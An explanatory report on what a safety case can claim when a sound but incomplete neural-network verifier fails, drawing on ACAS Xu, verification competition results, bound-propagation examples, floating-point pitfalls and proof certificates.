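# What a safety case should claim when a sound but incomplete check fails

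## Soundness, completeness and the safety case

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a program or a neural network behaves as its designers require. A verifier is a program that searches for such a proof. Most of the verifiers that engineers run on neural networks are sound but incomplete, which means that any proof they return is correct, but they fail to find proofs for some networks that do behave as required. When a verifier returns no proof, someone has to explain to a regulator or the head of a company why the system is still safe enough to use, or admit that they cannot. Engineers call the document containing this explanation a safety case, and the statement about a failed check is often the hardest part of it to write.

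ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, provides an example. It takes in the geometry of an encounter with another aircraft and issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. The original system looks up its answers in a table that is too big for current aircraft hardware. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani et al., 2026) reports that even a version cut down by a factor of about 180 exceeds 2 gigabytes, while a current flight management computer offers 512 megabytes. Researchers therefore trained small neural networks to reproduce the table's answers.

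In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked ten properties across 45 such networks with a verifier of the same name. The seventh property was that one particular network never advises a strong turn when the vertical separation between the aircraft is large. The verifier reached its time limit without finding an input that violates this property or proving that none exists.

Suppose that simulations have found no violation either, and that an engineer must now write the safety case for a drone carrying this network. She can say that one tool, with one time limit, did not settle whether the network ever advises a strong turn at large vertical separation. She cannot claim that it never does, since nobody has proved it, or that it sometimes does, since nobody has seen it happen. A year later, *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) presented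 another verifier, ReluVal, which finished the properties on which Reluplex had timed out, for the same networks and in much less time.

### What a check can return

A property is the precise statement that a check tries to prove. For a network f, it usually consists of a set X of inputs and a set S of acceptable outputs, and states that f(x) lies in S for every x in X. In the seventh ACAS Xu property, X contains encounters with large vertical separation, and S contains the outputs that rank neither strong turn as the best advisory. A counterexample is an x in X whose output falls outside S.

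A check can end in three ways. The result is *proved* if the verifier finds a proof, *refuted* if it finds a real counterexample, and *undecided* if it finds neither. Counting each network separately, Katz and colleagues reported 171 checks across their ten properties: 130 ended in a proof, 36 in a counterexample and 5 in a timeout. (Their table marks the proofs "UNSAT", for unsatisfiable, because the verifier poses its question as a search for a counterexample, and failing to satisfy that search is the good news.)

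A *failed check* is any result other than proved. Here it covers 36 checks with a known violation and 5 whose answer was unknown, so an author who writes only "failed" omits the distinction between them, which is the most useful information the verifier returned.

Refuting a property also shows only that the network violates the property as written, which doesn't always make the network unsafe. The second ACAS Xu property required that, with a distant and much slower intruder, "clear of conflict" should never have the worst score. Reluplex refuted it for 35 of 36 networks. The researchers later judged the behaviour acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advisory, which can produce a turn even when the intruder is far away. The counterexamples were real, but the property was stricter than safety required. For the eighth property, however, the counterexample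 exposed a real disagreement between the network and the lookup table, which simulations had also shown, and the researchers expected to retrain the network.

### Sound and complete

A check is *sound* if it never returns "proved" for a false property. It is *complete* if it proves the property whenever the property is true. Setting the truth against the result gives four combinations:

| | Check returns "proved" | Check does not return "proved" |
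|---|---|---|
| **Property is true** | Correct approval | False alarm |
| **Property is false** | Wrong approval | Correct refusal |

Soundness guarantees only that a check never approves a system that lacks the property. Unless the check is also complete, it can still raise a *false alarm*, a warning or refusal to approve when the property holds.

Soundness and completeness are each worth little alone. A program could be perfectly sound by answering "undecided" to every question, or complete by answering "proved" to every question. NIST's *SATE VI Ockham Sound Analysis Criteria*, the US standards agency's rules for an exercise comparing program analysers, guard against the first kind of program. One incorrect finding disqualified a tool, but the tool also had to return findings for at least 75% of the relevant sites in a test case, which are places in the code where a fault might occur.

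A check can end undecided because the tool runs out of time or because its method is incomplete. Reluplex is complete in principle, since with unlimited time it would settle every question of the kind it accepts, and its five undecided results were timeouts. Faster tools such as DeepPoly are incomplete by design. They compute an over-approximation, a set that contains every output the network can produce and possibly some that it cannot. If the whole set lies inside S, the property holds. If part of it lies outside S, the tool cannot determine whether the network can produce any of the outputs in that part. *Soundness and Completeness*, an online guide to network verification, adds that no method is sound, complete and fast at once for large networks, so better engineering can reduce the number of undecided results but not eliminate them.

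A verifier can leave many checks undecided. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 60,000 robustness checks on six image classifiers, each testing whether a slight change to the pixels of one picture could change the classifier's answer. The verifier that later won the competition had 1,000 seconds for each check and ran out of time on 2,994 of them, about 5%. The timeout rate ranged from 1.32% to 14.33% across the six networks. On the worst network, the verifier certified the correct answer for 60.28% of the test pictures and left 14.33% undecided, so the true share of pictures for which that network's answer is both correct and robust lies between 60.28% and 74.61%.

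Soundness is proved for a method, but the verifier that implements it is software and can have bugs and rounding errors. Reluplex ran on ordinary floating-point arithmetic, so its makers monitored the accumulated rounding error and reset the calculation when it grew too large. In the 2026 competition, eight of the thirteen tools returned at least one incorrect result, a count that includes violations reported without a valid counterexample. The winner had one and an unfinished newcomer had 955. The organisers treat a wrong answer as much worse than no answer. They award 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, give none for an undecided result, and deduct 150 for an incorrect one.

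### The same words in bug finding

The word "sound" is used in two ways for bug-finding tools. Xie, Naik and colleagues, in *Soundness and its Role in Bug Detection Systems*, call a bug finder sound if it detects every possible error of a certain class. That fits the usage above, because a tool that catches every error lets no faulty program through. But the blog post *A sound bug finder is an unsound correctness prover* makes a good case for the reverse. A theorem prover is sound if everything it proves is true. A bug finder tries to show that bugs are present, so it is sound if every bug it reports is real, even if it misses others.

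The two readings give different reasons for calling Coverity, a commercial bug finder for C and C++, unsound. Its makers called it unsound because it did not try to verify the absence of errors and sometimes skipped difficult code. The blog post calls it unsound because it sometimes reported errors that did not exist. NIST avoids the disagreement by counting both "buggy" and "not buggy" as findings. A tool is then sound if every definite finding is correct, and complete if it returns a finding for every site.

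The term "false positive" is used for two opposite errors. Xie and colleagues use it to mean a spurious warning about good code, while *Soundness and Completeness* uses it to mean an unsafe network that the verifier has passed as safe. If an engineer promises a regulator "no false positives" without defining the term, the regulator can't tell which error has been ruled out.

The rest of this report defines soundness, completeness and false alarms in terms of approval, and avoids the term "false positive". A sound check never approves a system that lacks the property, a complete check approves every system that has it, and a false alarm is a refusal to approve a system that has it.

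### Claim, argument, evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Carmakers, healthcare and the builders of high-rise housing are among those who have since adopted it. In its simplest form, a safety case has a claim, which the author wants the reader to accept; evidence, such as proofs, test results and records; and an argument that explains why the evidence supports the claim. Authors tend to leave out the argument. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published example for an AI system that gives evidence but no argument for the claim that the system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack. A careful author also records the reasons for doubting the case, which specialists sort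 into defeaters and assurance deficits.

The collision-avoidance networks show how a design can allow for checks that fail. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* set out to compress the lookup tables into networks while preserving safety and supporting certification. Christensen and colleagues describe the resulting hybrid design. The designers divide the space of encounters into 304,000 boxes and check whether every advisory the network can give in each box is consistent with the table. DeepPoly checks the boxes first, and slower tools, including Reluplex, check those it leaves undecided. Wherever the tools cannot confirm agreement, the aircraft carries the original table entries and uses those instead of the network.

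The claim in this case is that the combined system agrees with the table everywhere in its operating domain, the conditions under which it may run. The evidence is the result for each box. The argument is that every box has either a proof or a table entry. This holds whether or not the network would have been right in the undecided boxes, so the safety case needs no claim about that.

The people who build or operate a system normally write its safety case for readers who have the power to stop it. In European civil aviation, the applicant for certification writes the case and the regulator, EASA, reads it. AI companies are newer to the practice. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, treated full safety cases as an aspiration and offered initial guidelines for the company's training runs. As 卜 reported in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* for the Chinese news site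 Wallstreetcn, the guidelines require another member of the team to write a dissenting report that looks for holes in the case, and the training team must answer it. Senior leaders, each with a veto, then review the case, and internal oversight bodies and auditors can access it. Feakins and colleagues complain that safety cases in the AI literature mostly justify a finished model at deployment, while the established practice is to begin the case at the start of development and maintain it until the system is retired.

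Few of these readers will ever run the verifier themselves. They depend on the author's wording to learn which result it returned.

### Two gaps

The result of a sound but incomplete check can differ from whether a system is safe in two ways. The check does not approve some safe systems because it cannot prove that they are safe. It also covers only the specified property and inputs, so it misses failures outside them.

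The first gap is why "not proved safe" differs from "proved unsafe". A refuted result comes with a counterexample, an input that anyone can feed to the network. The organisers of the 2026 competition relied on this to settle disputes. When one tool reported a proof and another a violation, the tool reporting the violation had to produce its counterexample, and the organisers ran the network on it. An undecided result includes no counterexample, so it gives engineers no faulty behaviour to train away, and the network may have no fault at all. *Soundness and Completeness* lists "unknown means unsafe" first among common misconceptions.

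People also make the opposite mistake of treating "no counterexample found" as "proved safe". Attack programs search for inputs on which a network goes wrong. Any they find are real counterexamples, but a search that finds none has still left most inputs untried. A failed attack is some evidence that there is no fault if the search would very probably have found one, so the claim in the same guide that it teaches nothing about whether counterexamples exist is too strong. But engineers seldom know that probability, and it can be very low. Ladner and colleagues describe SoundnessBench, a benchmark with counterexamples deliberately planted where the standard attack struggles to find them. An engineer could not tell such a network from a robust one by the attack's result alone.

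The second gap remains even when every check returns a proof. Katz and colleagues proved that 42 networks never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead. This does not establish that the turn a network advises instead will keep the two aircraft apart. They left to future work the question of whether following the networks' advice avoids collisions, and proving all ten properties on every network would not have answered it.

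## Why a sound check rejects some safe models

No check can be sound, complete and certain to finish for all computer programs. Such a check is possible for neural networks, but on some networks it would take too long to be useful. Practical tools therefore rely on bounds that are quick to compute but sometimes too loose to prove a true property.

### Rice's theorem

The mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published the result for programs in 1953. No algorithm can correctly tell, for every program, whether the program has a given non-trivial property of its behavior. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it.

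The proof rests on the halting problem. In 1936, Alan Turing showed that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops. Suppose some analyser always finishes and is both sound and complete for the property "never prints a number above 100". For any program P, we can write a second program that runs P with its printing switched off and then prints 101. The second program violates the property exactly when P stops, so the analyser's answer would reveal whether P stops. This would contradict Turing's result, so the analyser cannot exist.

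An analyser that is sound and always finishes must therefore reject infinitely many safe programs. If it rejected only finitely many, its makers could add those to a list of approved programs and get an analyser that is sound, complete and always finishes, which cannot exist.

For each safe program, some sound analyser approves it, even if that analyser only approves programs on a fixed list of safe ones. So an engineer cannot cite Rice's theorem to explain why a particular check came back undecided.

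Rice's theorem does not determine how often tools fail in practice. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) tested eight software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code written in C, from single activation functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% of them and an incorrect one on 3%. The tools could not handle the remaining 86%, and Rice's theorem does not explain this because every question in the set was decidable by design.

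### Why exact answers about networks can take so long

Rice's theorem does not apply to a neural network of fixed size. Most networks that verifiers handle are built from ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Once each neuron is fixed in one of these two states, the whole network is a linear function, and a computer can quickly check whether a linear function ever leaves the acceptable set. A verifier could therefore always reach an answer by checking every combination of states. But n neurons have up to 2ⁿ combinations, so each ACAS Xu network, with 300 neurons, has up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

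Cleverer methods skip most of the combinations, but probably none can do so on every network, because deciding whether a network has a counterexample is NP-complete. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) traces this result to the *Reluplex* paper and to later work by Sälzer and Lange. It means that anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly, by running the network on it, but a fast method that always found one would also solve a large family of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

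A benchmark in the 2026 verification competition shows why verifying a neural network can be hard. It is built from 3-SAT puzzles, which are NP-complete. Each puzzle is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and solving it means making each variable true or false so that every clause holds. As Ladner and colleagues describe, the benchmark turns each puzzle into a network with a single hidden layer. Every variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, and every clause gets a neuron. For the clause above, the neuron could compute ReLU(c − a − b), which is 1 when the clause fails and 0 when it holds. Two more neurons per variable detect inputs that are neither 0 nor 1. The network has a counterexample exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a verifier that was fast on every such network would be fast on every such puzzle.

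*Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift* (Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the exponential worst case is inherent in the problem, not a defect of any one method. That is right if P and NP differ, as most computer scientists believe. But the conclusion applies only to the worst case. Four tools in the competition solved all 100 of the puzzle networks, half of which had a counterexample.

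A network's size is also a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but left 77 of 200 checks undecided on two vision transformers with roughly 70,000 parameters each. The transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU, and the benchmark's makers had removed the pictures that were easy to settle. For a ReLU network, the difficulty depends most on how many neurons can change state within the set of inputs under test. A neuron whose input is positive throughout that set is a linear function there, so the verifier need not consider two cases for it.

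Li and Nguyen used this fact to build ReluSplitter, another of the competition's benchmarks. Their program rewrites a network so that more of its neurons change state, without changing the function it computes. The new network is as safe as the old one but harder to verify. An undecided result can therefore come from how a network is written down rather than from what it does.

### A network with two neurons

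Tools that do not go through the cases compute an over-approximation. The cheapest kind is interval bound propagation, which stores only a lowest and a highest value for each neuron and carries these ranges forward layer by layer. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, describe the result as a box that contains every output the network can produce. A very small network is enough to show how the box comes out too big. It has one input x, between −1 and 1, two hidden neurons and the output

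y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

The output y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) is the absolute value of x, so y never exceeds 1 when x lies between −1 and 1. Interval arithmetic gives a looser bound. The inputs to the two neurons, x and −x, each lie between −1 and 1. ReLU replaces negative values with 0, so each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1. Adding the two ranges puts y between 0 and 2.

For y to reach 2, both neurons would have to output 1 at once. The first outputs 1 only at x = 1, and the second only at x = −1. The intervals do not capture the fact that the two neurons share an input, so the calculation allows a combination that cannot occur.

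Suppose an engineer wants to prove that y is at most 1.5, which is true. The computed bound is 2, so the check ends undecided. She then tries to prove that y is at most 0.9, which is false because y = 1 when x = 1. The bound is still 2, so the check gives the same undecided result for this false property as it did for the true one.

Gokavarapu and colleagues state this generally. Let V be the largest amount by which any permitted input overshoots the limit, so the property holds when V is at most 0. A sound verifier computes a number U that is at least V, and it proves the property when U is at most 0. A false alarm occurs when V is at most 0 but U is above 0. The limit of 1.5 produces a false alarm, because V is −0.5 and U is 0.5. For the limit of 0.9, V is 0.1 and U is 1.1, so the property does fail.

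The size of U is not a reliable guide to whether a property is true, because how far a bound overshoots depends on the looseness of the method as well as on the network. Here the true property misses by less than the false one, but the same function can also be written as 2·ReLU(x) − x. Interval arithmetic then adds a range from 0 to 2 to a range from −1 to 1 and gets an upper bound of 3. The true property now misses by 1.5, which is more than the false one missed by before.

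One way to get the exact answer is to split the input range at 0 and treat each half separately. When x is between −1 and 0, the first neuron outputs 0 and the second outputs between 0 and 1, so y is at most 1. The other half is symmetric, so y never exceeds 1 anywhere in the range. This proves the first property and suggests where to look for a counterexample to the second. The choice of split point matters, because splitting at 0.5 instead gives an overall bound of 1.5, which is only just enough to prove the first property.

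The other way is to bound each neuron with a straight line instead of a constant. If a neuron's input s lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then ReLU(s) never rises above the line u(s − l)/(u − l), which joins the two ends of its graph. With l = −1 and u = 1, this gives (x + 1)/2 for the first neuron and (1 − x)/2 for the second. The sum of the two lines is

(x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1.

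The x terms cancel and leave the exact maximum, without any splitting. Unlike the intervals, the lines capture the fact that one neuron's output falls as the other's rises.

### Depth, and the limits of straight lines

In a deep network, looseness in one layer's bounds carries into the next. Suppose the small network outputs 2y − 1 instead of y. Inputs between −1 and 1 then produce outputs between −1 and 1, so copies of the network can be chained together and the true maximum remains 1. The interval method gives an upper bound of 3 after the first copy, 7 after the second, 15 after the third and 2,047 after the tenth, while linear bounds give 1 at every depth.

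Linear bounds have limits of their own, and a second input is enough to expose them. Let p and q both lie between −1 and 1, and let

y = ReLU(p + q) + ReLU(p − q).

The true maximum is 2. Each neuron's input now lies between −2 and 2, so the line above the first neuron is (p + q + 2)/2 and the line above the second is (p − q + 2)/2. They add up to p + 2, which can be as large as 3. A tool with these bounds could not prove that y is at most 2.5, even though this is true.

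Better lines would not reduce the bound, because the line that joins the ends of the ReLU graph over the range from −2 to 2 is already the lowest upper bound that any convex relaxation of a single neuron can give. Any method that uses these input ranges and encloses each neuron separately in a convex shape therefore gets an upper bound of 3 or more. To get below 3, a tool has to consider the neurons jointly or split the problem into cases. Splitting by the sign of each neuron's input gives four cases, in which y equals 2p, p + q, p − q or 0, and none of these exceeds 2.

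| Method | Bound on the one-input network (true maximum 1) | Bound on the two-input network (true maximum 2) | Cost as networks grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 2 | 4 | About twice that of running the network |
| Linear bounds | 1 | 3 | Polynomial in the widths of the layers |
| Splitting on the sign of every neuron's input | 1 | 2 | Up to 2ⁿ cases for n neurons |

Splitting the inputs instead of the neurons is practical only when a network has few inputs. An ACAS Xu network has five, so halving every input range produces 32 boxes. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, so the same step would produce 2³⁰⁷² boxes. Verifiers for image classifiers therefore mostly split on neurons. The leading ones use branch and bound. They compute linear bounds and, if the bounds are too loose, split one neuron into its two states. They then repeat this on each resulting case until every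 case is proved or time runs out.

A few slow checks take up most of the time. Kaulen and colleagues verified image classifiers with a limit of 1,000 seconds per check, and for one training method this took 1,311 hours in total. With a limit of 100 seconds, it took 208 hours. The other 1,103 hours went to checks that were still unfinished after 100 seconds, and the extra results did not change their comparison of training methods.

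### How many checks end undecided

The most recent counts come from the 2026 competition, whose main track had 3,373 checks in 24 benchmarks. The table shows four of the thirteen tools, with the undecided column calculated by subtraction.

| Tool | Proved | Refuted | Incorrect | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN (1st) | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 | 208 |
| Vibecheck (2nd) | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 | 265 |
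| PyRAT (3rd) | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 | 694 |
| SuperSimple (9th) | 544 | 1,007 | 14 | 1,808 |

Konstantin Kaulen wrote SuperSimple as a plain baseline, to find out how far someone without specialist knowledge or large computers could get. It runs a standard attack to look for a counterexample, then tries linear bounds, without splitting the problem into smaller ones. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner and 27% as many proofs. Its 1,808 undecided checks include whole benchmarks on which it returned nothing.

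The winner left 208 checks undecided, about 6% of the total. Of these, 199 came from six benchmarks of image classifiers. It settled every check in thirteen other benchmarks, including ACAS Xu. Each of the three leading tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu checks, with a limit of 116 seconds per check. Those checks include the seventh property, on which Reluplex had timed out nine years earlier.

The 6% figure comes from this collection of problems and is weak evidence of how often a verifier will fail on another network. Benchmark makers choose problems to separate good tools from bad ones. For one pair of classifiers, they discarded every image that a basic linear method could certify, which raises the share of hard cases. Other problem sets are so easy that several tools solve every problem.

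Counts of proofs also need care, because some reported proofs may be wrong. On the two vision transformers, the winner proved 123 of 200 properties and no other established tool proved more, but a tool named ACT reported proofs of all 200. ACT may be far better at transformers than the other tools, but it returned ten incorrect results on other benchmarks. This benchmark was unlikely to expose a wrong proof, because its makers had already removed almost every picture on which an attack succeeded, leaving few known counterexamples to contradict one.

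### Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack

Researchers working on image classifiers usually report the gap as the difference between two percentages. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which a verifier has proved the network's answer correct and robust. Accuracy under attack is the share that the network still classifies correctly after an attack program has tried to change the answer.

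On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a common rule lets the attacker change every colour value by up to 8 steps on a scale of 255. Ladner and colleagues report two networks trained for certification under this rule, and α,β-CROWN certified 35.49% of the test pictures for the better one. *VanillaBench* (2026) reports accuracies between 27% and 64% for its robust models under AutoAttack, a widely used set of attacks, and the top of that range is much higher than the certified figure.

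The 64% and 35% figures come from different networks, so the gap of nearly 29 points between them does not measure how many safe pictures verifiers reject. Melis and colleagues explain that networks trained on attacked pictures tend to resist attacks well but be hard to verify. Networks trained with interval bounds are easier to verify but usually less accurate on ordinary pictures.

The true share for the certified network lies between 35.49% and 36.83%, since timeouts occurred on only 1.34% of the pictures. For the network that scores 64% under attack, we know only that the true share is at most 64%. It could be much lower if the attack missed many counterexamples.

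Even when both percentages come from one network, the gap between them has two components:

attacked − certified = (true − certified) + (attacked − true).

The first bracket contains false alarms, which are pictures that are robust but that the verifier could not prove robust. The second contains pictures that have a counterexample the attack failed to find. Someone who knows only the attacked and certified figures can calculate the total of the two brackets, but not the size of each.

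In the competition, unresolved checks can sometimes be divided into safe and unsafe cases using the answers from stronger tools. SuperSimple is useful here because it consists only of an attack and an incomplete proof method. The table shows the same calculation for its results on ACAS Xu and on SoundnessBench, the benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples. One SoundnessBench check is uncertain because the winner answered it incorrectly.

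| SuperSimple's results | ACAS Xu | SoundnessBench |
|---|---|---|
| Checks | 186 | 60 |
| Survived the attack | 148 | 60 |
| Proved | 54 | 11 |
| Gap (undecided) | 94 | 49 |
| False alarms within the gap | 85 | 3 or 4 |
| Missed counterexamples within the gap | 9 | 45 or 46 |

An engineer who assumed that every undecided property was true would have been right nine times in ten on ACAS Xu but wrong more than nine times in ten on SoundnessBench, even though the same tool reported the same result for undecided properties in both.

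## What a passed check leaves untested

A proof covers only one property and one set of inputs. It applies to a mathematical description of the network, and it is only as reliable as the program that found it.

### When the property misses the hazard

Most proofs about image classifiers concern robustness to small changes in a single picture. In *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, guidance for makers of self-driving cars, Khlaaf and Ryan doubt that such proofs support any safety claim, because the size of the permitted change is arbitrary and nobody can list in advance the pictures a car will meet. Engineers would rather prove that the network recognises pedestrians, but they have no mathematical definition of a pedestrian to use in the proof. Khlaaf and Ryan think verification is more promising for systems like ACAS Xu, whose required behaviour engineers can write down exactly. Their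 doubt goes a little too far, since a robustness proof can support a claim about sensor noise if the noise stays within the proved range, though that claim is much narrower than the one a carmaker needs.

The usual definition of robustness can also hold for a network that is wrong. *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, by Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, defines a network N as robust at a picture x if N(x′) = N(x) for every x′ within a distance ε of x. A network that reads a 7 as a 1, and does the same for every slightly changed copy, satisfies this definition because it doesn't mention the correct answer. Certified accuracy avoids the problem because it also requires the network's answer to be correct.

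Afzal and colleagues studied how often a formal violation would matter to a human expert. In one example, α,β-CROWN changed a handwritten 0 until the network classified it as a 6, but the changed picture does look like a 6. To avoid judging thousands of pictures by hand, they excused a counterexample if at least three of nine other classifiers gave the same answer as the network. For one network, the verifier found 695 counterexamples, and they excused 48 under this rule. They then checked these results by hand and found that 13 of the 48 were real errors and 44 of the other 647 were excusable, so 79 of the 695, or 11%, were not errors that an expert would count. (The paper prints 12.86%, which does not match its own counts.) For a network trained on colour photographs, the share was about 6%.

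The properties above were all refuted, but the same mismatch affects proved ones. If a permitted change can turn a picture of a 0 into one that people read as a 6, a network proved robust at the original picture is certain to label that 6 as a 0.

### Inputs outside the checked set

The input sets in published checks are often tiny. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe a benchmark for indoor robots in which the camera moves by around a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by around 1/4,000 of a degree, much less than a real robot's camera moves.

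Another benchmark in the same competition tests text classifiers for chatbots, including one meant to help a chatbot disclose that it is not human when a user asks. Its makers take a sentence, generate rewordings of it, and convert each into a list of 30 numbers. They draw the smallest box that contains all the rewordings, and the classifier passes if it gives the right class at every point in the box. A rewording that nobody generated may fall outside the box, where the proof does not apply. The proof also starts from the 30 numbers, so it does not cover the language model that produced them.

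A few benchmarks cover every input within stated limits. One consists of control tasks with two to six variables and requires a proof over the whole bounded range of each. The hybrid ACAS Xu design, with its 304,000 boxes, is feasible because it also has few variables, each with a bounded range. For images, engineers can check only the inputs close to each picture in a sample. The proof for each sampled picture is certain, but any conclusion about a new picture is statistical and depends on new pictures resembling the sampled ones.

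### The network on paper and the network in use

Verifiers treat a network as a function on real numbers, but the computer that runs it rounds those numbers. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds contain the exact output, and practically sound if they contain every output the deployed network can produce. They proved that theoretical soundness does not guarantee practical soundness, and built networks to exploit the difference.

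Rounding makes the result of a sum depend on the order of its terms. The standard 64-bit format cannot represent 2⁵³ + 1, so the computer rounds it to 2⁵³. Evaluated from left to right, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ therefore gives 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. In the 32-bit format the same thing happens at 2²⁴, so 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 0 in 32 bits and 1 in 64. Each neuron adds many terms, in an order that depends on the processor, the software library and the number of inputs processed together. On parallel hardware the order can change from one run to the next.

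Careful verifiers round their lower bounds down and their upper bounds up, but this guarantees the bounds only for the order in which the verifier adds the terms. Suppose the terms are 1, 1 and ω, where ω is 2⁵³. A verifier that adds the two 1s first gets 2 and then ω + 2. The computer can represent both numbers exactly, so both bounds are ω + 2. If the deployed network starts from ω and adds each 1 in turn, each addition rounds back to ω, so its output is below the verifier's lower bound. Exact arithmetic in the verifier would not help, because the exact sum is also ω + 2.

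A verifier could cover every order of the terms by finding the orders that give the lowest and highest results. Szász and colleagues show that sorting the terms by size does not always find these orders, and they suspect that finding them is NP-hard.

The researchers started with a classifier of handwritten digits already trained to resist small changes. They added a neuron that computes a sum like those above from constants, so its value depends on the computer, not the picture. In the chosen environment, this value causes other neurons to shift each of the network's scores to the next class, and accuracy drops from 98.11% to 0.11%.

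The behavior of two of their five networks depends on numerical precision, with one failing in 32 bits and the other in 64. The behavior of the other three, Order1 to Order3, depends on the order of addition. The researchers ran these three in eight environments, combining two software libraries, a CPU or a GPU, and batches of one or ten pictures. With the PyTorch library on a GPU, Order1 classified 0.11% of the pictures correctly in batches of one and 98.11% in batches of ten.

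They then ran eight verifiers, in ten set-ups, on the first 100 test pictures. Each network can be made to fail on nearly every picture, so they think a practically sound verifier should have proved none of them robust.

| Network | Environments in which it failed | Set-ups that wrongly proved pictures robust |
|---|---|---|
| Precision (the version that fails in the format the verifier does not use) | 1 of 2 | 10 of 10 |
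| Order1 | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Order2 | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| Order3 | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

The typical wrong result was 97 robust pictures out of 100, the same as for the original classifier. The four set-ups that detected Order2 were DeepPoly, DeepZ and the two tools built on them. Szász and colleagues attribute this to luck, perhaps because those tools compute wider bounds.

Order3 is the most debatable case. No environment in the experiment triggered it, so the proofs held for every deployment that Szász and colleagues tried. They argue that a verifier should still allow for every order a complex environment might use, because engineers can seldom list them all. That standard is sensible if someone may have tampered with the network, but it is stricter than necessary for an engineer who controls the hardware and software and can fix the order. Szász and colleagues also expect practically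 sound verifiers to need strong assumptions of this kind, with the bounds computed in the same order and precision as the network.

The modified networks are also easy to spot, because the added neurons have enormous weights, although an attacker could spread these over several layers. In an ordinary network, rounding matters mainly when an output lies very close to the limit. This happened in the 2025 competition, where the organisers found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. They therefore scored the results twice, first requiring an exact violation and then allowing a leeway of one millionth. With the leeway, 433 proofs went from correct to incorrect, 382 of them from a single tool.

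A property can be true as written but false once leeway is allowed. For 2026, Ladner and colleagues therefore ran every counterexample in one fixed software environment and stopped counting near misses as evidence against another tool's proof. They note that this makes the rulings repeatable but cannot establish, independently of any particular implementation, which borderline counterexamples are valid.

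### Errors in the verifier

*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of hidden counterexamples, built to catch verifiers that return wrong proofs. The researchers trained 26 small networks to misclassify chosen inputs while resisting attacks everywhere else, and kept the 206 counterexamples that strong attacks failed to find. Each counterexample violates a property that the verifier is asked to check, so any proof of that property must be wrong. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou all returned some of these wrong proofs.

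α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT shared a single fault. Both computed their bounds with a library called auto_LiRPA, which assumed that an average-pooling layer always moves its window by exactly the window's width. For other layers it produced wrong bounds without any warning. On one network, both tools "proved" all nine false properties, so an engineer who used one to check the other would have seen them agree. The library's developers have since fixed the fault.

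Marabou's wrong proofs involved other kinds of network, including vision transformers, and nobody has established the cause. In the 2023 competition, Marabou had reported proofs for every check in a vision-transformer benchmark, and those proofs were also unsound. That is a reason to be cautious about ACT's 200 proofs out of 200 in 2026.

A verifier can also parse a property incorrectly. Ladner and colleagues explain that the competition's original format for writing properties had no standard parser, so each team wrote its own, and the tools differed subtly in what they accepted. The version introduced in 2026 has a formal grammar and shared parsers.

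#### Certificates and independent checkers

One remedy is to require evidence for each proof, as the competition already does for each violation. The verifier can record its reasoning in a certificate, which a separate and much simpler program, the proof checker, can confirm.

The two-neuron network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1, shows how this works. Suppose the property is that y is at most 1.5. When x is 0 or more, y equals x, so a counterexample would have to satisfy

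y > 1.5, x ≥ y, 1 ≥ x.

Adding the three inequalities and cancelling x and y leaves 1 > 1.5, which is impossible. The certificate for this case is the list of multipliers (1, 1, 1), the number of times to count each inequality in the sum. The case where x is negative has a similar certificate, and the checker must also confirm that the two cases cover every x. A verifier may need hours to find the multipliers for a large network, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes writing the multipliers as fractions, so that the checker can work without rounding and nobody has to trust the verifier.

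The checker must also be reliable. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that Marabou's checker is written in C++ and uses floating-point arithmetic, which can introduce the same kinds of error. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) says that proving a mature verifier correct is close to infeasible, but describes a first checker that researchers have proved correct.

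Certificates can be extremely large. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) shrink them by removing unnecessary proof steps. Their best method cut proof size by 37% to 82% and checking time by 30% to 88%, but added 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time.

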